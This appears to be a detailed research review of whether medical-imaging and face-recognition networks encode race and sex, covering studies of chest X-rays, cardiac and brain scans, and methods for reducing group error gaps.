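Most of the information was evidently outside the heart, and maps of the most influential regions supported this. The strongest influence came from the heart in only 6% of the test images. In 42% it came from other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in another 50% from image artefacts, which are flaws that arise during scanning.

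In the artefacts, it can be hard to separate the effects of the patient's body from those of the scanner. In one common type, the scanner produces faint echoes of the patient's layers of skin and fat elsewhere in the picture.

The low score for cropped images probably understates how much can be predicted from the heart, because the outlines of the heart chambers alone gave 74.2%. The outlines also show the heart's position in the picture, which cropping removes, but the network probably missed something because it had few examples to learn from. The year of the scan may also have affected the results, because the white participants happened to have their scans earlier on average and the scanning procedure may have changed slightly. Lee and colleagues repeated their work on networks that outline the heart with participants matched by year and found no difference, but they do not report the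 same check for predicting race.

Ultrasound videos of the heart reveal much less about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on videos of 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested it at another Californian hospital. The network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, but race with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

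Duffy and colleagues then showed how a network can appear to recognise race without using any feature specific to it. They selected training data in which race was correlated with sex or age. In one example, men made up 80% of the white patients and 20% of the others. The AUROC for race varied from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the strength of the correlation. When the correlation was perfect, the network predicted race about as well as it predicted age or sex, because identifying one also identified the other. Changing the racial mix barely affected predictions of age and sex.

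This mechanism probably explains much of the weak result for ultrasound. Patients' diagnoses, without any video, predicted whether they were white with an AUROC of 0.62. The mechanism cannot easily explain the results for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together reached an AUROC of only 0.65.

Brain scans seem to hold more information about race than heart ultrasound does. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, believe they were the first to predict race from brain MRI scans. They trained two kinds of network on scans from ADNI and OASIS-3, which include people with dementia, and from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), whose participants are healthy. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The first score in each pair is for a SwinTransformer network and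 the second is for ResNet-50.

| Collection | Women | White people | Black people | Black people in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.87, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.77 | 17 |
| OASIS-3 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.91 | 39 |
| HCP | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.93, 0.84 | 33 |

The scores for white people look better than they are. The HCP test included 167 white and 33 Black people, so a program that called everybody white would score 0.91 for white people. The scores for Black people are more informative, since calling everybody Black would score only 0.28. But each test included so few Black people that a few mistakes change the score considerably, which may be why neither network is consistently better.

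Software had removed the skull and scalp from these images before training, so fat under the skin, which seemed to matter in the heart scans, cannot explain the result. The cue must come from the brain itself or the way the scanner recorded it. Achara and colleagues also trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on deliberately skewed data, to test whether they would use race or sex as a shortcut.

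### Bodies or recording conditions?

An anatomical explanation fits several of these results. Networks trained at one US hospital worked at others, and keeping the machine and its settings the same made no difference to full-image networks. Body composition and bone density differ on average between Black and white Americans. These differences can reflect diet, work and medical care as well as ancestry, so an anatomical cue would not make race a biological category. Gichoya and colleagues stress that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

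Nobody has found the anatomical differences that this explanation depends on. Body mass index and bone density were reasonable candidates, but neither accounts for the networks' scores, though body mass index is a crude measure that ignores where fat lies. Gichoya and colleagues also considered whether the networks might detect the physical effects of hardship and discrimination. These effects should build up over a lifetime and make race easier to predict in older patients, but the networks did about equally well in every age group.

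Results from other countries are also evidence against a simple anatomical marker. *Lost in Translation* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2026) applied networks trained on US chest X-rays to seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam. The networks still predicted sex and age accurately in most of the collections, but their predictions of race did not match the countries' populations. More than 99% of people in China, India, Japan and Vietnam would count as Asian in the US census, so a network that had learned a bodily feature shared by Asian people should have labelled nearly all patients from those countries "Asian".

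Unfamiliar machines alone probably don't explain this failure, because the predictions of sex and age remained accurate. But the network was trained only on images from the mix of Asian people living near a few US hospitals, and it may have learned features that are common in that mix and rarer in, say, India. The comparison also relies on census figures, because the researchers did not have each patient's self-reported race.

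The recording explanation accounts for the foreign results more easily, since there is no reason to expect a link between race and the way US hospitals take X-rays to exist in Japan. The link could still hold in both Boston and Atlanta if hospitals in the two cities tend to X-ray Black patients in similar circumstances. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that staff at two of their hospitals took X-rays in the same way regardless of race, but Lotter's results make that assumption doubtful. The recording explanation does not account for the AUROC of 0.99 that Burns and colleagues obtained with one model of machine and nearly fixed settings, unless there are further differences in positioning, processing or medical equipment that nobody has yet measured.

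The best explanation is probably that the networks combine many weak cues of both kinds. Suppose each cue alone gives an AUROC of 0.6, about what the disease labels give. If the cues are unrelated within each group and follow bell curves with equal spread, ten of them together give 0.79, and 66 give 0.98. Real cues overlap, so a network would need more of them, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels that could supply them. Combining cues would explain why removing any one cue or region made so little difference. This explanation is also hard to disprove, because ruling out a dozen cues one at a time is little evidence against the rest.

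Burns and colleagues suggest a prospective study that uses the same machine, settings and procedure for every patient and controls for disease and body build. If networks still predicted race almost perfectly from such images, recording conditions could hardly be the main reason. If their performance fell sharply, much of the signal that seems to come from patients' bodies would instead come from differences in their care.

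## Testing whether a model uses the race or sex it encodes

A network trained to detect disease may also learn to encode race, and the worry is that race then influences its diagnoses. A network that encodes race and makes more errors for some racial groups isn't necessarily using race, although people usually argue that it is. Both findings are common, but a network can encode race without using it, and error rates can differ because one group's patients are younger or less ill than another's.

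### Probes of disease models

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a disease model encodes race in their preprint on race in X-rays. They trained a network to detect diseases in the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, then trained a probe to predict race from its embeddings. The probe's AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". They warned that radiologists, who can't see race in an X-ray, would not notice if a model used it to misclassify Black patients.

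Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, replied that a probe can't support the claim about decisions. They used the same X-rays, divided in the same way into training and test images, and trained race probes on four different networks. These are the AUROCs on CheXpert:

| What the network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
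|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to diagnose patients by race. The probe still predicted race just as well from its embeddings as from those of the disease networks.

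A probe score therefore needs a baseline. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.93 for predicting sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race from the embeddings of another chest X-ray model. These figures alone don't show that the model encodes this information because it learned to detect disease.

A model's last step can ignore race even when it uses every number that encodes it. Suppose an embedding consists of x₁ and x₂, the disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race corresponds to the sign of x₁ − x₂. A probe that computes x₁ − x₂ will assign patients with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) to different races, but both patients have a disease score of 4. The two tasks use the same features with different weights. Glocker and colleagues argue that a model like this may be safe to use.

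The comparison with the photograph network doesn't show that the disease network is such a model, so the researchers looked for other evidence. They trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, but it detected disease no better than the ordinary network. They also plotted the main directions in which the embeddings varied. In the ordinary disease network, younger patients clustered towards "no finding", the label for X-rays without any of the listed diseases, but race and sex showed no visible pattern.

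Some of their statistical tests linked race to the network's outputs, and they acknowledge that the plots could miss weak effects. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but this does not show that it didn't. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) similarly argues that encoding a demographic group is not unfair in itself but gives a model the capacity to discriminate.

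### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The evidence for unequal errors comes largely from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained networks on three datasets, both separately and combined: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, and ChestX-ray14, which comes from a US government research hospital. Together the datasets contain 707,626 images. They focused on the "no finding" label. A false positive for this label means the network labeled an ill patient healthy, so they called its false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate.

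In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection in the study with race and insurance data, the networks underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients and Hispanic patients more often than others. The underdiagnosis rate was also higher for patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was instead highest for men and for patients over 80, although the test set had very few healthy X-rays from patients that old.

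Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less of the opposite error, in which the network labels a healthy patient ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have increased both errors, and concluded that the networks selectively label members of these groups as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show whether the networks were biased, because the groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In CheXpert, 15% of X-rays from white women under 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 7% for those over 40. For Black women the figures are 21% and 9%. A network that learns this pattern will give younger-looking chests a higher score for "no finding", and so miss more disease in younger patients. Black patients in CheXpert are on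 average eight years younger than white patients, so the network could underdiagnose Black patients more often by using age alone.

Mistaken labels are a harder problem. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and in a check against radiologists' annotations its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. The reports may also contain doctors' mistakes. If doctors recorded 20 of a group's 100 ill patients as healthy, a network that recognises all 100 as ill will appear to make 20 errors, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes will appear to make none. The test images came from the same records as the training images, so their labels may contain the same errors. A fair network could therefore show a gap between groups, and an unfair one could show none.

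Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a separate objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari's team replied to both objections. In their original paper, the team had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' bias. They had also argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because a patient wrongly labelled healthy is at a disadvantage either way. The harm they describe doesn't depend on whether the network uses race, age or neither.

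Glocker and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from differences between the patients. They kept the same networks but drew new test sets from the original test images, picking some images more than once, so that each racial group had a similar age distribution and a similar share of patients with each condition. The table compares the results for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

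| Measure | Hospital data | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected | CheXpert | Original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| | | Resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
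| | | Resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |

Most of the underdiagnosis gap disappeared, so age and the mix of diseases probably explain most of it. The gap for effusion remained. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises this research by saying that racial disparities tend to disappear after such corrections. That summary fits the results for "no finding" but not those for effusion.

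A network that used race could well produce the effusion gap. In CheXpert, 41% of white patients' X-rays and 33% of Black patients' X-rays show an effusion, and training pushes a network's scores towards these frequencies. If the network used race and the image evidence was otherwise equal, an unclear X-ray that scored 0.50 for a white patient should score about 0.41 for a Black patient. In MIMIC-CXR, where the figures are 27% and 16%, it should score about 0.34. The network would then detect fewer effusions in Black patients and raise fewer false alarms for them, and Glocker and colleagues found both. Resampling the test images would not remove the gap, because the network would have learned the link between race and effusion in training.

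But the same results would appear if Black patients' effusions were smaller on average, or if doctors recorded them differently. Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's X-rays and found similar gaps. They suggest the gaps come from the test patients rather than from bias in the model. This is only moderate evidence, because effusions were rarer among Black patients in both training sets, so both networks could have learned the same bias.

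### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether the gap in its errors between groups changes too. They alter the network because researchers can't easily change a patient's race in an X-ray the way they can swap a name in a job application.

They began with age and pleural effusion. Their network has shared layers that produce the embedding, followed by two separate last steps, one predicting effusion and the other age. During training, corrections from both steps adjust the shared layers, and the researchers multiply those from the age step by a number they choose. A positive number makes the shared layers learn features that help predict age, while a negative number reverses the corrections, so the layers learn to make age harder to predict.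 If the number is zero, the result is an ordinary effusion network.

The researchers trained 125 networks, using 25 different multipliers with five random starts each. They used a probe to measure how strongly each network encoded age. In the ordinary networks, the probe's estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for networks trained only to predict age.

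Brown and colleagues also measured how much each network's sensitivity and false positive rate changed with patients' age. They then calculated the correlation across networks between this error gap and the strength of the age encoding. If the gap consistently grows as the encoding gets stronger, the errors depend on encoded age, and they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut. If the gap doesn't change, the encoding is probably incidental.

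To check the method, they repeated it on data in which they had strengthened or removed the link between age and effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with stronger encoding had larger error gaps.

| Training data | Average age difference, with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

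The test found a strong shortcut where the researchers had encouraged one and no shortcut where they had removed the reason to use one. They also compared networks from which a probe could predict patients' age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data, a difference that the probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

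Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race, using networks that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays of Black and white patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have a larger gap in errors between the two groups, with a correlation of 0.47. Some networks were as accurate as the ordinary network and had a smaller gap. This is much better evidence that a chest X-ray network can use race than a probe provides, although it covers one condition in one hospital's data.

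One network that identifies skin conditions from images encoded age strongly, and its error rates for acne changed by up to 53% per decade of age. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. By the usual argument, these facts would have led to the wrong conclusion, that the network relied on age to identify acne. But changing how strongly the network encoded age had no clear effect on the age gap in error rates. The correlation was 0.18, just short of statistical significance, so a weak shortcut is possible. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as a condition looking different in different groups or having less reliable labels in some of them.

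The method can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes. It also requires networks that vary widely in how strongly they encode the attribute, and groups large enough for reliable error rates. Training a network to discard age may remove features it needs to detect disease, and in the effusion experiment the networks that encoded age least were also less accurate.

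*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) concludes more generally that encoding protected attributes leads to unfairness, and reports that reducing shortcuts narrowed error gaps on data similar to the training data. The acne network and the effusion networks trained on balanced data show that encoding these attributes doesn't always lead to unfairness.

### When removing age or sex makes a diagnosis worse

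Another way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove it from the embeddings and check whether diagnosis gets worse. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, did this for age and sex with six networks that process chest X-rays or retinal photographs. He calculated the direction in which the average embedding for women differs from the average for men, and did the same for patients over and under 60. He then removed both directions and trained a new disease classifier on what was left. The AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of network and diagnostic task.

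A classifier would lose accuracy in this way if it used age as a stand-in for disease, but also if it used only genuine signs of disease and ageing affected the same part of the body. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both change the optic disc. To distinguish these cases, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differed by at most two years. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer predict who is ill, so removing them should not reduce accuracy if the classifier had used them only as a shortcut. Accuracy should still fall if the signs of ageing and disease overlap.

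After matching, any remaining loss was too small for the test to detect reliably. For an enlarged heart, a small loss remained when Sharma matched patients by age alone but disappeared when he also matched them by sex, so the original classifiers had evidently used both. One collection of retinal photographs had too few patients to match by sex, and the study did not examine race.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed information about race, age and sex together. In classifiers built on one network's embeddings of CheXpert X-rays, the difference in underdiagnosis between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With another network it barely changed, from 10.6 to 9.6 points. Probes could still recover some information about race afterwards, so the remaining gap could still involve race. The reduction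 could also have come from removing age rather than race.

### Training on deliberately skewed data

Researchers can also train a network on data in which sex helps predict the answer, then test it on data in which that relationship is reversed. Achara and colleagues did this with brain scans from the ADNI collection, training networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In their skewed training sets, one sex was more common among the healthy people and the other among the patients. The test sets had the opposite skew. They also trained baseline networks on data with the same proportion of patients, but with a similar mix of women and men in training and testing.

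A network that looked only for signs of Alzheimer's should do about equally well in both cases. But performance fell markedly with the sex-skewed data, especially in recognising people with the disease. Performance fell less when the researchers skewed the data by race, but the collection has so few Black participants that they could create only a milder skew, so the two results are not directly comparable.

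The fall in performance has another possible cause. If a training set contains few men with Alzheimer's, a network may fail to learn how the disease looks in men. Achara and colleagues therefore used heat maps to rank brain regions by their influence on the networks. They then checked whether the regions that gained influence after skewed training were also important in networks trained to predict sex or race.

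The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.85 for sex, but only 0.32 and 0.08 for race. Some correlation would arise anyway, because both sets of changes were measured from the same baseline network. A test that allowed for this found a significant link in only three of the six comparisons. The study gives reasonable evidence that these networks will use sex when it is strongly predictive in the training data, but much weaker evidence that they will use race. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary hospital data.

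### Ranking patients and setting a threshold

Unequal errors can mean that a model is worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in some groups, or that it does so equally well but gives one group higher scores. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested which applies to chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia, on the embeddings of each of nine existing networks, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive cases in a separate set of images.

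In these models, a false positive is a prediction that a finding is present when it is absent. The table compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest values in each hospital's data.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
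| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median difference expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

The models' ability to rank patients may still differ somewhat between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the median AUROC difference was 0.060, but a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance, even before correction for the number of models tested. In CheXpert, the median was 0.034 and the threshold was 0.065. Lotfinia and colleagues stress that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

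The results differed when the researchers tested patients from all hospitals together, with 40 of the 117 models having a significant race difference in AUROC. A difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races in this combined test, because all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert.

Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models typically raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without a finding, compared with 28% of white patients'. But they detected only 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported similar opposing errors.

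A shift in scores is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the average score is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill patients. This gives

AUROC = Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 0.92

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In group B, every score is higher by 0.5, or half a standard deviation, so the averages are 0.5 and 2.5. The distance between healthy and ill patients is still 2, so the AUROC is still 0.92. With a shared threshold of 1.5, the results are:

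| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 84.1% |

Healthy people in group B are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in group A, and ill people in group A are about twice as likely to be missed as those in group B. A threshold of 2.0 for group B would make both rates the same as in group A.

None of this shows whether the model uses race. It might recognise members of group B and add 0.5 to all their scores because the disease was more common in that group in the training data. The model would then clearly be using race, but the ranking within each group would not change. Or the model might not encode race at all, and healthy people in group B might score higher because they are older or have other conditions that resemble the disease. The figures in the table would be the same in both cases,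 so equal AUROCs are not evidence that a model ignores race.

Lotfinia and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the race difference in false positive rate. When they compared patients of similar age at the same hospital whose X-rays showed the same view, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant difference. The gap also depended little on how the networks had learned their features. The median gap within hospitals was 9.2 percentage points for the nine existing networks, 9.6 for networks trained further on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and 9.3 for a network with random weights.

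The features learned in earlier training are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gap. But the classifiers built on those features all learned from the same hospital labels, and Glocker and colleagues' probe could predict race to some extent even from a network with random weights. Any of these classifiers could have used race. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to vary how much information about race the classifiers receive and see whether the shift in scores changes with it.

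## What hiding, rebalancing and erasing race and gender achieve

Developers who find that a model treats groups differently can change its input, its training, its embeddings or its decision threshold. Some of these changes reduce what the model encodes about race or gender, and others make its error rates more equal across groups. Few do both, and most require data labeled by group.

### Hiding the attribute

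The simplest remedy is to leave race or gender out of the data, but this fails when other features reveal them. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' occupation classifiers still had gender gaps after the researchers removed names and pronouns from the biographies. Photographs and X-rays have no separate entry for race or gender that could be deleted.

Hiding an attribute can also cause errors. The World Health Organization's usual cut-off for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A model that is not given patients' sex and uses a single cut-off of 125 will flag some healthy women and miss some anaemic men.

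In *Bias, awareness and ignorance in deep-learning-based face recognition*, Wehrli, Hertweck and colleagues tested blinding, a form of hiding that works on face embeddings. Blinding calculates each group's average embedding, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and removes those directions from every embedding. If the average is (0.6, 0.2) for women and (0.2, 0.2) for men, only the first number differs, so blinding sets it to zero for everybody. The averages of four ethnic groups differ in at most three directions, so removing them leaves most of a 128-number embedding intact.

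The researchers blinded the embeddings of FaceNet and of a network trained on VGGFace2, using about 40,000 photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild, and then trained new probes. The table gives F1 scores. Guessing would score 0.25 for ethnicity and 0.50 for gender.

| Network | Probe | Ethnicity, before and after | Gender, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Linear | 0.96, 0.23 | 0.91, 0.43 |
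| VGG | Neural network | 0.96, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.89 |
| FaceNet | Linear | 0.95, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.43 |
| FaceNet | Neural network | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.90 |

After blinding, linear probes could no longer predict race and gender, but a small neural network still could. Blinding also hardly changed the recognition errors. The networks misjudged about 10% of the pairs of Caucasian faces and 15% of the pairs of African faces both before and after it.

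Wehrli and colleagues conclude that reducing a network's "awareness" of ethnicity does not reduce its bias, and they recommend better training data. But their test could hardly have given a different result, because both faces in every pair came from the same ethnic group, so the directions that separate the groups contributed little to telling them apart. The result shows that this kind of blinding doesn't equalise errors, but more thorough removal might have a different effect.

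### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach leaves race and gender in the embedding and tries to stop the model from relying on them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose the weights θ that minimise max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>(θ)

Here L<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g, such as the blond men in the hair-colour task.

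Suppose 990 training examples belong to a large group and 10 to a small one. Classifier A has an average loss of 0.1 in the large group and 2.0 in the small one, so its overall average is 0.119. Classifier B has average losses of 0.2 and 0.3, so its overall average is 0.201. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average and would select A, while group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2.0 for A and 0.3 for B, and would select B.

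Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training data. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so there is no worst-off group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO left the worst-group accuracy of fully trained networks on CelebA at 41.1%. When they stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%.

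Discarding images works almost as well. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest. This leaves 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% over four standard tests, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, and training was seven times as fast.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed even less of the network. They trained it in the usual way, froze everything except the last step, and trained a new last step on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They compared this method with published results for others:

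| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last step | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The method works because the embedding already holds the intended features. In one experiment, a network learned from pictures in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On ordinary test pictures, it got only 38.4% of the worst group right. When plain grey replaced the backgrounds, the same network reached 94%.

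Retraining the last layer could not recover the intended feature in artificial images where that feature was hard to learn and an easy cue always agreed with the label, because the network had not learned the feature well enough. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can help the group on which the model performs worst but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

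The averages in the table are weighted by each group's share of the training data, so they show how the improvement affects overall accuracy. Among 1,000 people in CelebA's proportions, about nine are blond men. After its last step is retrained, the model labels about four more of these men correctly, but its total mistakes rise from 47 to 87. This doesn't seem worthwhile for hair colour, but it may be if the small group consists of ill patients who would be sent home because of the ordinary model's mistakes.

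### The need for group labels

All of these methods use group labels, and the labels may matter most when developers choose between trained models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained many networks with different settings, tested them on a separate set of labelled images, and kept the one that was most accurate on its worst group. With this selection, even ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA. When the researchers chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four tests fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

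Collecting such labels can be legally difficult. EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

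Some researchers therefore try to find the exceptions automatically. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for training examples whose embeddings are closer to the average embedding of another category than to that of their own. A blond man's embedding, for example, may be closer to the average for people who are not blond. The method then shrinks the parts of the embedding that separate these exceptions from the rest of their category, and retrains the model's last step with exceptions and ordinary examples equally represented.

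Without group labels, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to group DRO's 74.5%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. The method depends on a strong shortcut. If gender influences the embedding only moderately, blond men will not stand out, and it will not find them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, also split the training data without group labels, dividing it in half by how clearly each example resembles its own category. They then train the network to find a rule that works in both halves. Across their main tests, worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. But their method still needs a smaller set of examples with group labels to fit the last step and choose the final model.

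A small labelled set may not be enough when the exceptions are very rare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several methods with little data and a very strong shortcut. They kept the shortcut in the data used for choosing models, which left too few exceptions to choose reliably. Software meant to label the groups automatically also worked poorly. The most consistent method in their tests generates altered versions of the training images to break the link between shortcut and label.

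Every method needs some counterexamples to the bias in its training data, unless it gets information from elsewhere. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) point this out in *DISCO*, where they train a model so that its predictions are unrelated to a labelled attribute among people with the same true answer. For yes/no decisions, this means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in every group. If every blond person in the data is a woman, the labels fit "blond" and "blond and female" equally well, and nothing in the data favours the intended rule.

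### Erasing an attribute from embeddings

Training the last step on balanced data leaves gender in the embedding, so the shortcut can return when somebody trains another last step on skewed data. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty during training that pulls together the average embeddings of women and men with the same hair colour. When they trained a new last step on the skewed data, worst-group accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 40.7% without the penalty. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%, which is still well above guessing.

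Other methods try to erase the attribute from finished embeddings. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left. LEACE calculates in a single step the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from predicting gender better than it could without the embeddings. This requires women and men to have the same average embedding.

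Giving two groups the same average embedding can prevent a linear classifier from telling them apart, but a nonlinear classifier may still be able to. Suppose that one number in the embedding is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups. Training a linear classifier gives this number a weight of zero, because a nonzero weight would help with half of the women and hurt equally with the other half. A neural network can learn to recognise every woman by checking whether the number is far from zero.

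Öztürk and colleagues found almost exactly this with ArcFace templates. After LEACE, a linear classifier predicted gender with 48.0% accuracy, no better than guessing, but a neural network reached 96.0%, about the same as on the original templates.

Adversarial training aims to defeat more powerful classifiers. One network changes the embeddings, and a second, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the result. The two train in turns, with the first adjusting its weights to make the adversary's predictions worse. Because the first network is trained against only this adversary, it may move the information into a form that the adversary doesn't currently use. In one version that Öztürk and colleagues tested, the adversary's accuracy was at most 51.8%, but a neural network that they trained afterwards reached at least 62.2%.

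How well a method hides an attribute can therefore be judged only by the best available attack. A method can also appear to succeed because it makes the templates useless for recognition. One earlier method reduced gender prediction to chance accuracy, but the templates had become nearly identical, and the system recognised fewer than 0.1% of true matches at a strict threshold.

### What TEMPER keeps and what it costs

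Öztürk and colleagues designed their own method, TEMPER, in response to these failures. It converts each ArcFace template into a shorter list of numbers. The conversion starts from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which templates vary most. Adversarial training then makes gender harder to predict, while another term in the loss keeps two templates of the same person about as similar as before.

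They tested it and ten earlier methods with four kinds of classifier, trained on one collection of faces and tested on different people from another. They counted gender prediction as close to chance if the best classifier was at most 52.5% accurate. They measured recognition as the share of true matches the system accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. With the original templates, the system accepted 97.6% of true matches, and gender could be predicted with 96.0% accuracy.

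| Best attack on gender | TEMPER, true matches accepted | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| At most 52.5% | 82.4% | 76.7% |
| At most 55% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| At most 60% | 94.2% | 87.9% |
| At most 70% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

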